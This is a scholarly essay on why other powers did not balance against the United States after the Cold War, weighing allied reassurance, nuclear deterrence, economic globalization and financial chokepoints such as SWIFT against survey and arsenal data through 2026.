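Michael Mastanduno's *Preserving the Unipolar Moment* (1997) puts more weight on policy, arguing that American officials had reassured the other major powers about security while competing with them economically. Mastanduno wrote that the main security concern of many countries in Europe and Asia was "how to prevent the United States from drifting away", in a passage that Ikenberry quotes in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (2001).

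Germany and Japan had good reasons to want the United States to stay. American protection saved them money and let them avoid rearming on their own, which would have alarmed their neighbours. Both also depended on access to the American market.

Walt accepted that American strength would always attract some suspicion. In his Boston Review essay *In the National Interest* (2005), he asked how Washington could keep the benefits of primacy while provoking as little resistance as possible. His advice, as Layne summarises it, was to use force sparingly, avoid acting alone and make concessions on matters such as climate change. On this view, other states stay reassured only as long as Washington keeps to such a policy. If it began to threaten its allies or take most of the gains, they would probably start to balance against it, with the countries it harmed most doing the most.

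Lieber and Alexander argue that American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups. This explanation does not require other states to trust Washington. A French government could find Washington arrogant and still have no reason to arm against it. On their account, if Washington found new targets, those states should start to balance, but others should not. Paul, in a passage Layne quotes, similarly thought a hard-balancing coalition was unlikely as long as the United States did not challenge the sovereignty and territory of a large number of states. One of his reasons was that the United States, unlike earlier dominant powers, did not need to annex land to become richer or stronger.

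### Layne and Waltz on intentions that can change

Waltz and Layne thought such reassurance was fragile, because a leading state's next government may not share the present one's intentions. In 2006 Layne added that misjudging intentions is more dangerous under unipolarity. When there are several great powers, a state that misjudges one can seek help from the others or leave them to deal with the danger. Under unipolarity it has no comparable power to turn to, so he thought the leader had to prove that it was harmless.

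This is a good argument for caution, but a cautious government does not have to balance against the United States. An ally that is unsure of American intentions may be even less sure that it could survive without American support, and opposing the United States could provoke the hostility it fears.

Layne also denies that the United States was ever as restrained as its admirers say. In 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted to consult the West Europeans "without limiting U.S. freedom of action unduly". Five years later his successor, John Foster Dulles, told the West German chancellor that Washington could not commit to consulting allies in advance. Layne finds the same habit in the Suez crisis, Vietnam, and Bosnia and Kosovo, where European allies complained but could do little. Ikenberry himself records an Eisenhower official's quip that if a future German government asked the Americans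 to leave, the United States would double its forces.

These examples weaken the claim that institutions bound American power tightly. They give less support to Layne's own forecast, because the allies stayed with the United States through all of them. The Soviet threat could explain their patience before 1991, but not their patience over Kosovo.

Layne is less convincing about democracy. Ikenberry and others argue that a leading state frightens other democracies less if it is a democracy itself. Layne replies that democratic Britain and France went to war with democratic Germany in 1914. But many scholars would not count Germany as a democracy, because its chancellor answered to the emperor, not to parliament.

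### The loss of allied trust since January 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That April he announced tariffs of 20 percent on goods from the European Union and 24 percent on goods from Japan, and both later accepted a rate of 15 percent. He wanted the United States to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, and at first refused to rule out taking it by force. In January 2026 he threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, Germany, France and Britain, until the United States could buy Greenland, but he dropped the threat within a week. He also questioned NATO's future and promised to withdraw troops from European bases.

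Walt calls this strategy "predatory hegemony" in *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026). All great powers drive hard bargains with rivals, but a predatory one also does so with its allies. It would rather gain at its partner's expense than accept a deal that benefits both but benefits the partner more. Foreign Affairs' *America the Predatory Hegemon* (2026), an interview with Walt, lists tariffs, threats of territorial conquest and military intervention among Trump's methods.

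German opinion of relations with the United States worsened very quickly. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans Increasingly See Strains in U.S.-Germany Ties as Germans Remain Pessimistic* (2026), 74 percent of Germans called relations good in 2024, 27 percent in 2025 and 21 percent in 2026. A quarter now see the United States as a partner in dealing with China, about half the share in 2024. A quarter also see it as a partner in regulating AI, which Pew had not asked about before.

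Other surveys found similar distrust elsewhere in Europe. In June 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a poll of 15 countries in which only one person in ten regarded the United States as an ally. A majority doubted that it would help them if they were attacked (Henley, *Only one in 10 Europeans now see US as an ally*, 2026). A growing number saw it as a rival or an adversary, especially in Denmark, France, Spain and Switzerland (CBS News, *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally*, 2026).

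The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, surveyed more than 18,000 people in the European Union and published the results in October. According to naTemat's *Tylko co trzeci Europejczyk ufa USA*, a Polish news report on the survey, 36 percent considered the United States trustworthy. The share who named it as the Union's most important partner had fallen from 51 to 29 percent in two years. The United States still ranked first, according to BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026), but Britain and Canada had gained ground. ECFR's figure of one in ten is probably lower because its polls have usually offered "necessary partner" as an alternative to "ally".

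Trust varied widely between countries. Only 25 percent of Germans and 30 percent of the French found the United States trustworthy, compared with 58 percent of Poles and 60 percent of Romanians. Bertelsmann's researchers attribute this to different views of the Russian threat. Their explanation fits Poland, where only 10 percent of people wanted the Union to develop a closer partnership with Russia, compared with 19 percent in Germany. But it doesn't fit Romania, where 25 percent wanted a closer partnership.

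Europeans have distrusted Washington before. Layne cites a 2006 poll in which they rated the United States a greater threat to international stability than China or Iran. In Pew's surveys, the share of Germans who called relations with the United States good rose from 18 percent in 2020, during Trump's first term, to 71 percent in 2021, after Joe Biden replaced him. Waltz and Layne were right that a change of leader can undo years of reassurance, but the recovery in 2021 suggests that another change can restore much of it. Henley reports that many Europeans expect relations to improve once Trump leaves office.

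### Balancing or self-reliance?

So far, lower trust has mostly made Europeans want to rely more on themselves. UNN's *Europeans want the creation of their own EU army* (2026) reports a survey by GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank. More than a third of Europeans surveyed, including a majority of Germans, considered the United States a security threat. Yet about 77 percent of respondents in NATO countries, including the United States, would vote to stay in the alliance. About 71 percent of respondents in the European Union wanted the EU to have its own army, and 78 percent wanted it to develop its own defences alongside NATO.

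These answers make sense if Europeans mainly fear abandonment. People who expect American troops to leave want European troops to replace them, but if they feared an American attack, they would want the Americans gone. Ikenberry expected abandonment to be the greater worry because the United States is so far away. The Bertelsmann survey also suggests this, since 73 percent of Europeans wanted Europe to go its own way, but 62 percent also supported closer partnership with the United States in selected areas, regardless of who governed it.

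The timing of German rearmament also suggests that distrust of the United States did not start it. Germany began rearming in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, when 82 percent of Germans called relations with the United States good. Rearmament accelerated in 2025, when that share fell sharply, so doubts about Washington probably explain some of the acceleration.

The closest any states came to balancing was in January 2026, when Germany, France and several other European countries sent a few dozen soldiers to Greenland for a Danish-led exercise. Trump threatened tariffs within days. The countries would hardly have sent soldiers then if the United States had not wanted the island, so the deployment arguably passes Brooks and Wohlforth's test for balancing. It did not offset American military power, but it made using force against an ally more politically damaging.

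Lieber and Alexander's explanation fits this episode well, because the response came where Washington had threatened an ally's territory. The episode is harder for Walt to explain, because his theory implies that allies should balance when they see the leader's intentions as aggressive, and many Europeans now see American intentions that way. He could reply that Russia remains the greater threat because it is closer and has invaded a neighbour, and that Europeans still need American help against it. Walt expects predatory hegemony to work for a time but considers it "doomed to fail" in the long run (quoted in Preble's *Some Thoughts about Power*), though like Waltz he gives no date.

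Ikenberry was right that resentment would not quickly produce a coalition. But he also hoped that the separation of powers would prevent abrupt threats against allies, and it did not. Many Europeans want to stay in NATO although they no longer trust the United States, which suggests they value the alliance more for its protection than for any restraint it puts on Washington.

Less than two years is a short time to judge any of these theories. European governments cannot quickly replace American satellites, transport aircraft and air defences, so even a government that wanted to balance against the United States would first have to become less dependent on it. The early stages of that effort would look much like rearmament against Russia. European governments would give better evidence of balancing if they asked American troops to leave, promised to defend Greenland against an American attack,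 or kept rearming after Russia had made peace and cut its forces.

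## Did nuclear weapons make counterbalancing unnecessary?

A government that could destroy American cities after an American attack has less need to trust Washington. Five of the seven second-tier powers have nuclear weapons: Russia, China, Britain, France and India, which has had them openly since its 1998 tests. Some scholars think this is why they formed no coalition. Earlier coalitions formed because a dominant state might conquer its neighbours, and nobody can safely conquer a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

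### Why a few surviving weapons can be enough

Before 1945, an attacker usually had to beat the defender's army before it could do much harm to the defender's cities, and a state that could not match the attacker on the battlefield needed allies. A state with a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that a first strike cannot wipe out, can lose every battle and still destroy the attacker's cities. The attacker would then lose far more than it could gain by conquest.

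The relative size of the two arsenals matters little, as long as the stronger side cannot destroy the weaker side's weapons first. Allies also become less useful, because their troops add little to a nuclear threat that is already enough to deter an attack. Their nuclear weapons are a doubtful substitute for a state's own, because an ally that used them would expose its own cities to retaliation. Waltz notes that West Europeans began to doubt the American guarantee in the 1950s, as Soviet strength grew.

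He thought very small nuclear forces could deter. In 2000 he estimated that China had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. The missiles were immobile and used liquid fuel, so American forces might have destroyed them on the ground. But he doubted that the United States would attack and risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if it missed a few.

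This is hard to reconcile with Waltz's forecast that other powers would restore the balance. He called balancing "a strategy for survival", but if about twenty missiles protected China, it is unclear what more it needed. By 2000 he had also stopped counting Russia as a great power, although it still had thousands of warheads.

The same article contains a possible answer to this objection, because he says there that states balance to preserve an "autonomous way of life". A state can be safe from invasion and still lose autonomy, for instance if another country's navy controls the sea lanes to its ports. But a government might reasonably decide that this much autonomy isn't worth an arms race, so there is much less reason to expect balancing to return.

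### Monteiro's conditions for lasting unipolarity

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, built a theory of unipolarity on nuclear deterrence. *Unrest Assured* (2011) divides the states below the leader into major powers, which have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against any state, and minor powers, which do not. In practice his major powers are the nuclear states, so North Korea is in the same class as China, and Japan is in the same class as the Pacific island of Niue.

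Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) argues that unipolarity can last in a nuclear world, because the leader's superior conventional forces do not threaten the survival of a state that can retaliate. Without nuclear weapons he would have expected it to end quickly. But he thinks deterrence is not enough, because a state also needs economic growth to remain viable in the long run. The leader therefore has to meet two further conditions:

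- It must accommodate the economic growth of rising powers, which means not obstructing their trade, investment or supplies of raw materials.
- It must uphold the military status quo in their regions, neither extending its own dominance there nor withdrawing.

If the leader lets rising powers grow and keeps to the status quo, Monteiro expects them to stop short of a global military challenge. Otherwise, he expects them to put more of their wealth into conventional forces until one or more can match the leader's reach. He argued that China had remained a regional military power because Washington had let it grow and had kept to the status quo in East Asia, even though China's economy was larger relative to America's than the Soviet Union's had ever been.

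The theory predicts more trouble from weaker states. A minor power that quarrels with the leader cannot deter it and, since the Soviet collapse, has had no rival great power to turn to. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that none of it would have happened "if we still had the Soviets as our patron". Such a state has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the leader has a reason to attack before the state gets them.

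Reviewing Monteiro's book in Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (2015), the political scientist Michael Beckley objected that no state had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Monteiro answered that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea had already started theirs by then. That is a fair reply, but it means unipolarity can at most have kept these programmes going.

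### What nuclear states still compete for

Beckley mainly objected that nuclear deterrence may make conventional war safer to start. If neither side dares to use nuclear weapons, China could fight a short war over Taiwan with less fear of escalation. He also denied that China was satisfied with the status quo, since it wanted Taiwan, disputed islands and an end to the ring of American alliances near its coast. China's defence budget had stayed level as a share of output, but it had grown by 170 percent in a decade. He pointed out that the United States came to dominate its own hemisphere in the late nineteenth century while spending about 1 percent of output on defence.

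Monteiro replied that a contest for East Asia is only regional. Even if American forces left the region, China could not stop them from intervening elsewhere, and the world would still be unipolar. This reply defends his claim about unipolarity but somewhat weakens the nuclear explanation, because China was arming against American forces even though it already had a deterrent.

Layne, the second reviewer, argued that governments want more than survival. He gave the example of Germany, which built its fleet before 1914 partly for status, although Britain did not threaten its existence. Monteiro dismissed this example because it came before nuclear weapons. Layne also listed fighting that involved nuclear states, including Chinese intervention against American forces in Korea in 1950 and the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. Monteiro pointed out that his theory concerns relations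 between nuclear states, and that in several of these cases only one side had nuclear weapons.

Layne had a better example, which Monteiro did not address when he answered the others. After the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, each superpower could destroy the other, but they kept competing intensely in conventional weapons. Monteiro could have replied that Washington was trying to contain the Soviet Union and that, under his theory, containment provokes arming. That would make the Cold War consistent with the theory, but it would also show how little nuclear weapons restrain competition once relations are bad.

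Layne also thought the theory contradicted itself. If fear of nuclear war keeps a rising power from challenging a leader that accommodates it, the same fear should keep it from challenging one that doesn't, because the war would be just as deadly. Economic containment also works slowly and may fail, so its target would do better to wait. Monteiro replied that a state will run greater risks when its long-term survival is in danger. He added, with some justification, that Layne had spent his career arguing that rising powers balance even against a benevolent leader. But he did not explain very well how arming would help. A larger navy can protect oil shipments, but it cannot reopen the American market or make American firms sell machinery.

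Later events partly test Monteiro's theory. The United States came close to what he meant by containing a rival's growth when it put broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022. His theory implies that China should then have built up its military faster and for wider purposes. A consultancy has found that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). Yet China has not raised the share of its output spent on the military, and in 2023 it was still far behind in most of the equipment needed to fight a long way from home. So far this looks more like a faster regional build-up than the global challenge he predicted.

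### Could the United States have destroyed the other arsenals?

The nuclear explanation depends on some weapons surviving an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubted that they would in *The End of MAD?* (2006), whose title refers to mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. They argued that American weapons had steadily improved while Russia's force had decayed and China's had modernised at a "glacial pace". Using a simple model of a nuclear exchange, they concluded that the United States was close to being able to disarm the long-range forces of both countries in a first strike. They called this nuclear primacy.

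Experts in both countries criticized the argument. The Belfer Center's *We Can't Stay MAD Forever* described it as a simplified numerical calculation that paid less attention to the "ugliness and vagaries of war". According to Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, Russian commentators found both the logic and the method faulty, then quickly turned to speculating about why the article had been published.

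The standard for a successful first strike is also extremely high. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a comment on a website about Russian forces, stresses that Lieber and Press meant destroying every Russian strategic launcher. If one survived, the United States could lose a city, and it is hard to think of a dispute with Russia or China after 1991 that would have been worth that risk. On this reasoning, an arsenal can deter even when most of it is vulnerable.

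Some arithmetic shows what a defender can do about growing vulnerability. Suppose that an attacker destroys each weapon with probability k, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of n weapons survives is then

1 − kⁿ.

If a state has twenty missiles and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is 64 percent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each missile rises to 99 percent, the chance that at least one survives falls to 18 percent, and the state needs about 100 missiles, five times as many, to get back to 64 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each missile's fate is independent of the others', but in practice a single intelligence success might reveal many launchers at once.

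Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, extended the argument to nuclear arsenals in general. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. States have mainly protected their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by concealing them, for example on submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press argued that greater accuracy had undermined hardening and that better sensors had undermined concealment. AI may make hidden weapons even easier to find. Elsewhere, Lieber and Press accept that there was a nuclear stalemate in the later Cold War, but they point out that very accurate weapons could now destroy some targets with almost no radioactive fallout. An attacker might therefore be more willing to consider such a strike.

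They also used this vulnerability to explain why nuclear states had kept competing, since deterrence was "neither automatic nor permanent". If they are right, Russia and China held back even though their arsenals were not secure. Their leaders may have believed that the arsenals were secure, which would be enough to affect policy. China's arsenal was still small more than a decade after the 2006 article, so its leaders either doubted that the United States could disarm them or thought that some chance of retaliation was protection enough.

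In a 2011 article, Monteiro cited Lieber and Press and listed among American advantages the chance of a "splendid" first strike on Russia, one that would leave it unable to retaliate. In the same article he classed Russia as a state able to deter the United States. The two statements are compatible because, by his definition, such a state needs only a plausible chance of avoiding defeat, which is much less than assured survival.

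### China's nuclear expansion

China's arsenal has since grown fast. The table gives the Pentagon's and SIPRI's estimates as reported in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026).

| Date | Chinese warheads | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2024 | low 600s | Pentagon |
| January 2026 | about 620 | SIPRI |
| 2030 | more than 1,000 (projection) | Pentagon |

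*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's total at about 600 in July, with more in production. Kristensen and Korda also wrote SIPRI's chapter, *World nuclear forces* (2026), so the two figures are not independent.

China's nuclear buildup may have slowed. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, but it would need to add roughly 75 to 95 a year to have 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also noted slower production in 2024 without explaining it. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cited an earlier Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 warheads by 2035.

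The estimates of missiles differ more. SIPRI believes China had loaded hundreds into three new silo fields in the north by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026). A draft Pentagon report puts the number at more than 100, according to *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*, a news report by the Bosnian outlet Dnevni avaz.

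The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) finds some support for this in Chinese sources. It argues that since the 1960s, the size and shape of the force have depended on which country China's leaders saw as their main adversary. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union. The United States is a more demanding opponent, so the same strategy now requires more weapons.

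China's nuclear arsenal looks more like an attempt to secure its ability to retaliate than a race for parity with the United States. China has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, which has a stockpile of 3,700. SIPRI estimates that China has deployed only about 34, against roughly 1,800 for the United States. China's new silos also help protect its ability to retaliate, because an attacker would have to find and hit many more targets. But SIPRI thinks China could eventually have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia. A force of that size would also help China keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, as Beckley feared.

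Even if China is adding missiles only because American weapons and sensors have improved, its nuclear expansion is a form of hard balancing, since it would probably have built fewer against a weaker United States. Its aim may still be limited to survival, and a thousand warheads would not help it fight in Europe or the Middle East.

Capabilities alone do not easily explain the timing of China's nuclear buildup. Lieber and Press thought China's arsenal was vulnerable in 2006, but its rapid growth came more than a decade later, as relations with Washington worsened. This fits Walt's emphasis on intentions. It also partly fits Monteiro's argument, since the United States was turning from accommodating China's growth to obstructing it, although he expected the response to be mainly conventional.

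### The states without nuclear weapons

Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons after 1991, and they did not balance against the United States either. If a secure deterrent made balancing unnecessary, these two countries should have had the most reason to arm or find new allies. The American nuclear guarantee protected them from Russia, China and North Korea, but it could not serve as a deterrent against the United States itself.

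Jeffrey Taliaferro, the third reviewer in the roundtable, raised a similar difficulty. If every state without a deterrent is in extreme danger, as Monteiro's theory holds, it is puzzling that so few defied Washington or tried to build a bomb. Monteiro's classes were never meant to separate Japan from Niue, but the difference matters here because Japan, unlike Niue, could have built nuclear weapons, and Waltz expected it to. Germany also had the industry to build them, but reaffirmed in 1990 that it would not.

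The record of the seven second-tier powers is nearly the opposite of what a simple nuclear explanation predicts. Russia and China have the largest nuclear arsenals of the seven and are the only two that have armed against the United States. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons and have not done so.

The explanation works best for Russia in the 1990s. Its army was in ruins and NATO was preparing to move closer to its borders. An earlier great power in that position would have urgently sought allies. In 1993 Moscow dropped its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, so it was evidently relying on them to make up for its conventional weakness. Without them, it would have had a much stronger reason to seek a military alliance with China, even if China had little interest in one.

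## Did economic globalization make hard balancing too costly?

Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons, but both depended on trade, and the United States was the world's largest market. A state that balanced against it might have lost American customers, loans and machinery. It might also have been unable to build modern weapons without foreign parts. And it may have had little to fear from the United States, if conquering a rich country no longer makes the conqueror much richer. These are separate claims about the economic cost of balancing, the means and the motive, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

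### Access to the American market

China probably had the most to lose by balancing against the United States. By the mid-2000s it sold about a fifth of its exports there, and its factories relied on foreign investment and machinery. American leaders hoped trade would also make China peaceful. President Bill Clinton told Congress in January 2000 that helping China into the World Trade Organization would "plainly advance the cause of peace in Asia" (quoted in Stephen Brooks's *Producing Security*, 2005).

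Fear of losing market access can restrain a government only if it expects to lose that access. Congress gave China permanent normal trade terms in 2000, four years after the Taiwan crisis, when China was already buying ships and aircraft to use against American forces. Washington did not impose broad tariffs until 2018. Perhaps Beijing kept its build-up small enough for Washington to tolerate, which would fit with its military spending staying a steady share of output. But China also earned much of the money for the build-up from trade, so globalization helped it afford a later challenge after making an early one expensive.

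American companies and consumers came to depend on China too. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that such ties do not tightly constrain American security policy. If they are right, trade gave the smaller economies more reason for caution than it gave the United States.

This explanation also requires the leading state to reward countries that don't balance against it. Germany and Japan never balanced against the United States, and in 2025 Trump put tariffs on their goods anyway.

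### Weapons that few countries can make alone

Brooks focuses more on production than on trade. Multinational companies increasingly divide the making of a single product among foreign subsidiaries, subcontractors and partner firms. Governments have traditionally preferred to make their own weapons, to keep foreigners from interrupting the supply and rivals from buying the same technology. Brooks concludes that this no longer works because no state, not even a great power, can stay at the leading edge of military technology without substantial foreign involvement.

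Brooks acknowledges that nobody has systematic data on how widely firms have dispersed their production, so the case rests on particular industries and countries. The Soviet Union tried to make almost everything itself, and in the early 1980s the chief of its general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that it had fallen behind in electronics. Central planning had many other faults, so isolation explains only part of the lag.

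Even American arms makers struggled after the Cold War. According to *Globalized Security*, a study of the defence industry, the Pentagon's procurement budget fell by 70 percent, and mergers cut the number of defence firms from 36 in 1993 to eight in 1999. With fewer orders to cover the cost of developing a weapon, firms had good reason to look for foreign partners and customers. But the same study counted eight American production lines for military aircraft still operating. The United States could still have made many weapons by itself, while smaller arms-producing countries had less choice.

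*Defense Industries and Global Dependency* (2006) argues that this gives Washington influence over other states' foreign policy. In 2006, for example, Washington refused to license the American technology in transport aircraft that Spain wanted to sell to Venezuela, and the sale fell through. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defence missiles. Turkish firms had made hundreds of parts for the F-35. Turkey has since flown a fighter of its own design, but it uses American engines.

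These cases help explain why a medium-sized power would struggle to arm against the United States alone. They explain less about Germany, which could have pooled its industry with France's if it had wanted to. They also explain little about China and Russia, which have armed without matching American technology in every area. Dispersed production also helped China, the most likely challenger, to learn, because foreign firms brought machinery and know-how to their factories there.

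### Does conquest still pay?

When Germany occupied France in 1940, it used French mines and factories for its own war effort. A conqueror gains less from a factory that performs only one stage of a process spread across several countries. Taiwan's chip plants need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, so an invader could capture the plants and still be unable to run them. Governments that understand this should fear conquest less and so have less need for a coalition.

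Brooks finds that dispersed production significantly promotes peace among the great powers. He does not find this effect elsewhere, and thinks that dispersed production has on balance harmed relations among developing countries. His later book, *The Political Economy of Security*, examines 16 ways economic factors affect wars, civil wars and terrorism. According to a summary in Dartmouth's *New Books Network Podcast* (2026), he concludes that trade and globalized manufacturing sometimes promote peace and sometimes damage it.

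The argument that conquering rich countries is no longer profitable probably adds little to the explanation of why nobody balanced against the United States, since hardly anyone in Berlin or Tokyo expected an American invasion. If true, it would also weaken one reason not to balance, because Japan would have less to fear from China and less need of American protection. And governments want territory for reasons other than money, as China did when it claimed Taiwan long before Taiwan made chips.

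### Trade and alliances before 1914

Europe before the First World War counts against the argument that economic ties deter balancing. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, yet Britain sided with France and Russia against Germany. French savers lent heavily to Russia, which strengthened the alliance between the two countries. Norman Angell argued in 1910 that conquest was no longer profitable. He was largely right about what a general war would cost, but governments fought one anyway.

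Brooks replies that today's economy resembles that of 1870–1914 in its extensive trade and international finance, but that the dispersal of production across countries is new. Germany in 1914 imported food and raw materials but made its own guns and warships, so its leaders could imagine fighting without foreign factories.

This is a good reply about weapons. It is weaker on access to markets, because Germany's leaders built a battle fleet even though it put the country's overseas trade at risk. The recent research that Brooks reports adds little support. It finds that states that trade with each other are less likely to come into conflict, but a government can arm against a trading partner for decades without fighting it.

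Germany also found substitutes for some of what it lacked. Its explosives industry had relied on nitrate from Chile, and when the British blockade stopped the shipments, German chemists made nitrates on a huge scale using nitrogen from the air. Dependence on imports had not kept Germany out of the war, but it gave Germany a strong reason to develop an alternative.

### Farrell and Newman on network hubs

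Older theories of economic dependence mostly looked at pairs of countries, where one is vulnerable if, for example, it needs the other's oil and has no second supplier. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman look at networks. Banks want to join the payment network that other banks already use, and each one that joins makes the network more attractive to the next, until most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over one can use it for political ends. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

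Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Both require control of the hub and suitable laws and agencies. The United States could read much of the world's internet traffic, for instance, but lacked the legal means to make its internet companies shut other countries out. Several administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests.

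Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system that the future Citibank was developing in New York. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT refused to share its records with investigators in the 1990s, but the US Treasury obtained them by subpoena after the attacks of September 2001. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made the subpoena especially hard to resist.

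### The sanctions on Iran and Russia

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved a provision allowing sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving them. The European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned the service the next month, and SWIFT disconnected the banks, including Iran's central bank. Iran made reconnecting them one of its main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

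Farrell and Newman doubted that the United States could easily have cut Iranian institutions off from SWIFT against united European opposition. Something close to this happened in 2018. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement despite European objections, and SWIFT again cut off key Iranian institutions, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for European payment channels independent of the United States. France, Germany and Britain set one up for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

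Russia had much longer to prepare. Western politicians first discussed cutting it off from SWIFT in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. Vladimir Putin answered that other countries were already looking for ways to depend less on the dollar, and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Russia built its own messaging system, and China opened a payment system for the yuan in 2015. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments removed several of Russia's largest banks from SWIFT and froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, but the war continued.

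The financial threat worked better on Russia's partners. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that helped finance Russia's arms industry, and several large Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. This is some of the best evidence that economic dependence restrains balancing, because the threat limited China's support for the one major power aligned with it.

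### How dependence can deter and then provoke

Dependence on a hub gives a government a reason to behave and also a reason to leave. A little algebra shows how the two are related (it is only an illustration, not Farrell and Newman's). Let L be what a state would lose if the leader cut it off. Let d be the chance of that if it defies the leader, and c the chance if it cooperates. Defiance then adds an expected cost of

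(d − c)L,

while a state that cooperates still faces an expected loss of cL, and would pay up to that amount for an alternative that protected it completely.

Suppose that L is 100 and d is 50 percent. If the leader almost never punishes cooperative states, so that c is 2 percent, defiance adds 48 to a state's expected loss, and an alternative is worth only 2 to a state that cooperates. If c rises to 20 percent, defiance adds only 30, and the alternative is worth 20. The leader therefore loses influence by using the weapon carelessly, even if the weapon does as much damage as before. An alternative is worth 50 to a state that expects to defy the leader, which may be why Russia and China have worked hardest on alternatives.

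Farrell and Newman expected states to stay in a network until the costs outweighed the benefits. They thought American allies mattered most, because the West Europeans control some important hubs and could credibly build others. They reported that America's decision to cut the Chinese firm ZTE out of supply chains had prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. This was years before Washington restricted sales of AI chips. Reliance on American-controlled satellite navigation raised similar worries.

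### How far have states moved away from the dollar?

The table compares the dollar with its main rivals in central banks' reserves and in payments over SWIFT. The earlier figures come from Anews' *US dollars share of global reserves shrinks amid policy uncertainty* (2026). The latest reserve figures are the International Monetary Fund's, as reported in Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?* (2026). The latest payment figures are SWIFT's, as reported by the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ in *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT в октябре достигла исторического минимума* (2026).

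| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar, share of reserves | 71.2% (early 1999) | 56.7% (June 2026) |
| Euro, share of reserves | 19.1% (early 2025) | 20.6% (June 2026) |
| Yuan, share of reserves | 2.0% (early 2025) | 2.1% (June 2026) |
| Dollar, share of SWIFT payments | 50.5% (December 2025) | 51.3% (October 2026) |
| Euro, share of SWIFT payments | 21.9% (December 2025) | 20.8% (October 2026) |
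| Yuan, share of SWIFT payments | 2.7% (December 2025) | 3.0% (October 2026) |

The dollar's share of reserves has fallen by about half a percentage point a year since 1999, so the decline began long before the sanctions on Russia. The share was about 59 percent before the invasion of Ukraine and still 58.5 percent in early 2025, which does not suggest a rapid move out of the dollar. The economist Steven Kamin, quoted by Anews, attributes much of the longer decline to reserve managers adding currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars. Canada and Australia are American allies, so a government trying to escape American influence would be unlikely to choose their currencies.

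The latest fall in the dollar's share may have more to do with American policy. Central banks added almost $100 billion in euros in the second quarter of 2026, mainly through deliberate purchases, while their dollar holdings stayed at roughly $7.5 trillion. Olu Sonola of the rating agency Fitch blamed an earlier part of the decline on uncertainty about American policy, including tariffs and the threats over Greenland. Holding euros offers some protection against sanctions the United States imposes alone, but none when the European Union joins in, as it did when both froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

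Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that people pay too much attention to these figures, since governments have been moving dollars from official reserves to state banks and pension funds. China's state banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank does. The statistics also leave out gold, which a government can keep in its own vaults. Central banks now hold more of their reserves in gold than in American government bonds, according to Varghese's *US dollar loosens grip on central bank reserves worldwide*, partly because the price of gold has risen.

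Russia has moved furthest from the dollar and the euro, largely because it had to. A Kremlin official said that the two currencies made up only 15 percent of Russia's international settlements by the end of 2025, as reported in Реальное время's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до максимума с 2014 года* (2026), though people outside Russia can't easily check that figure.

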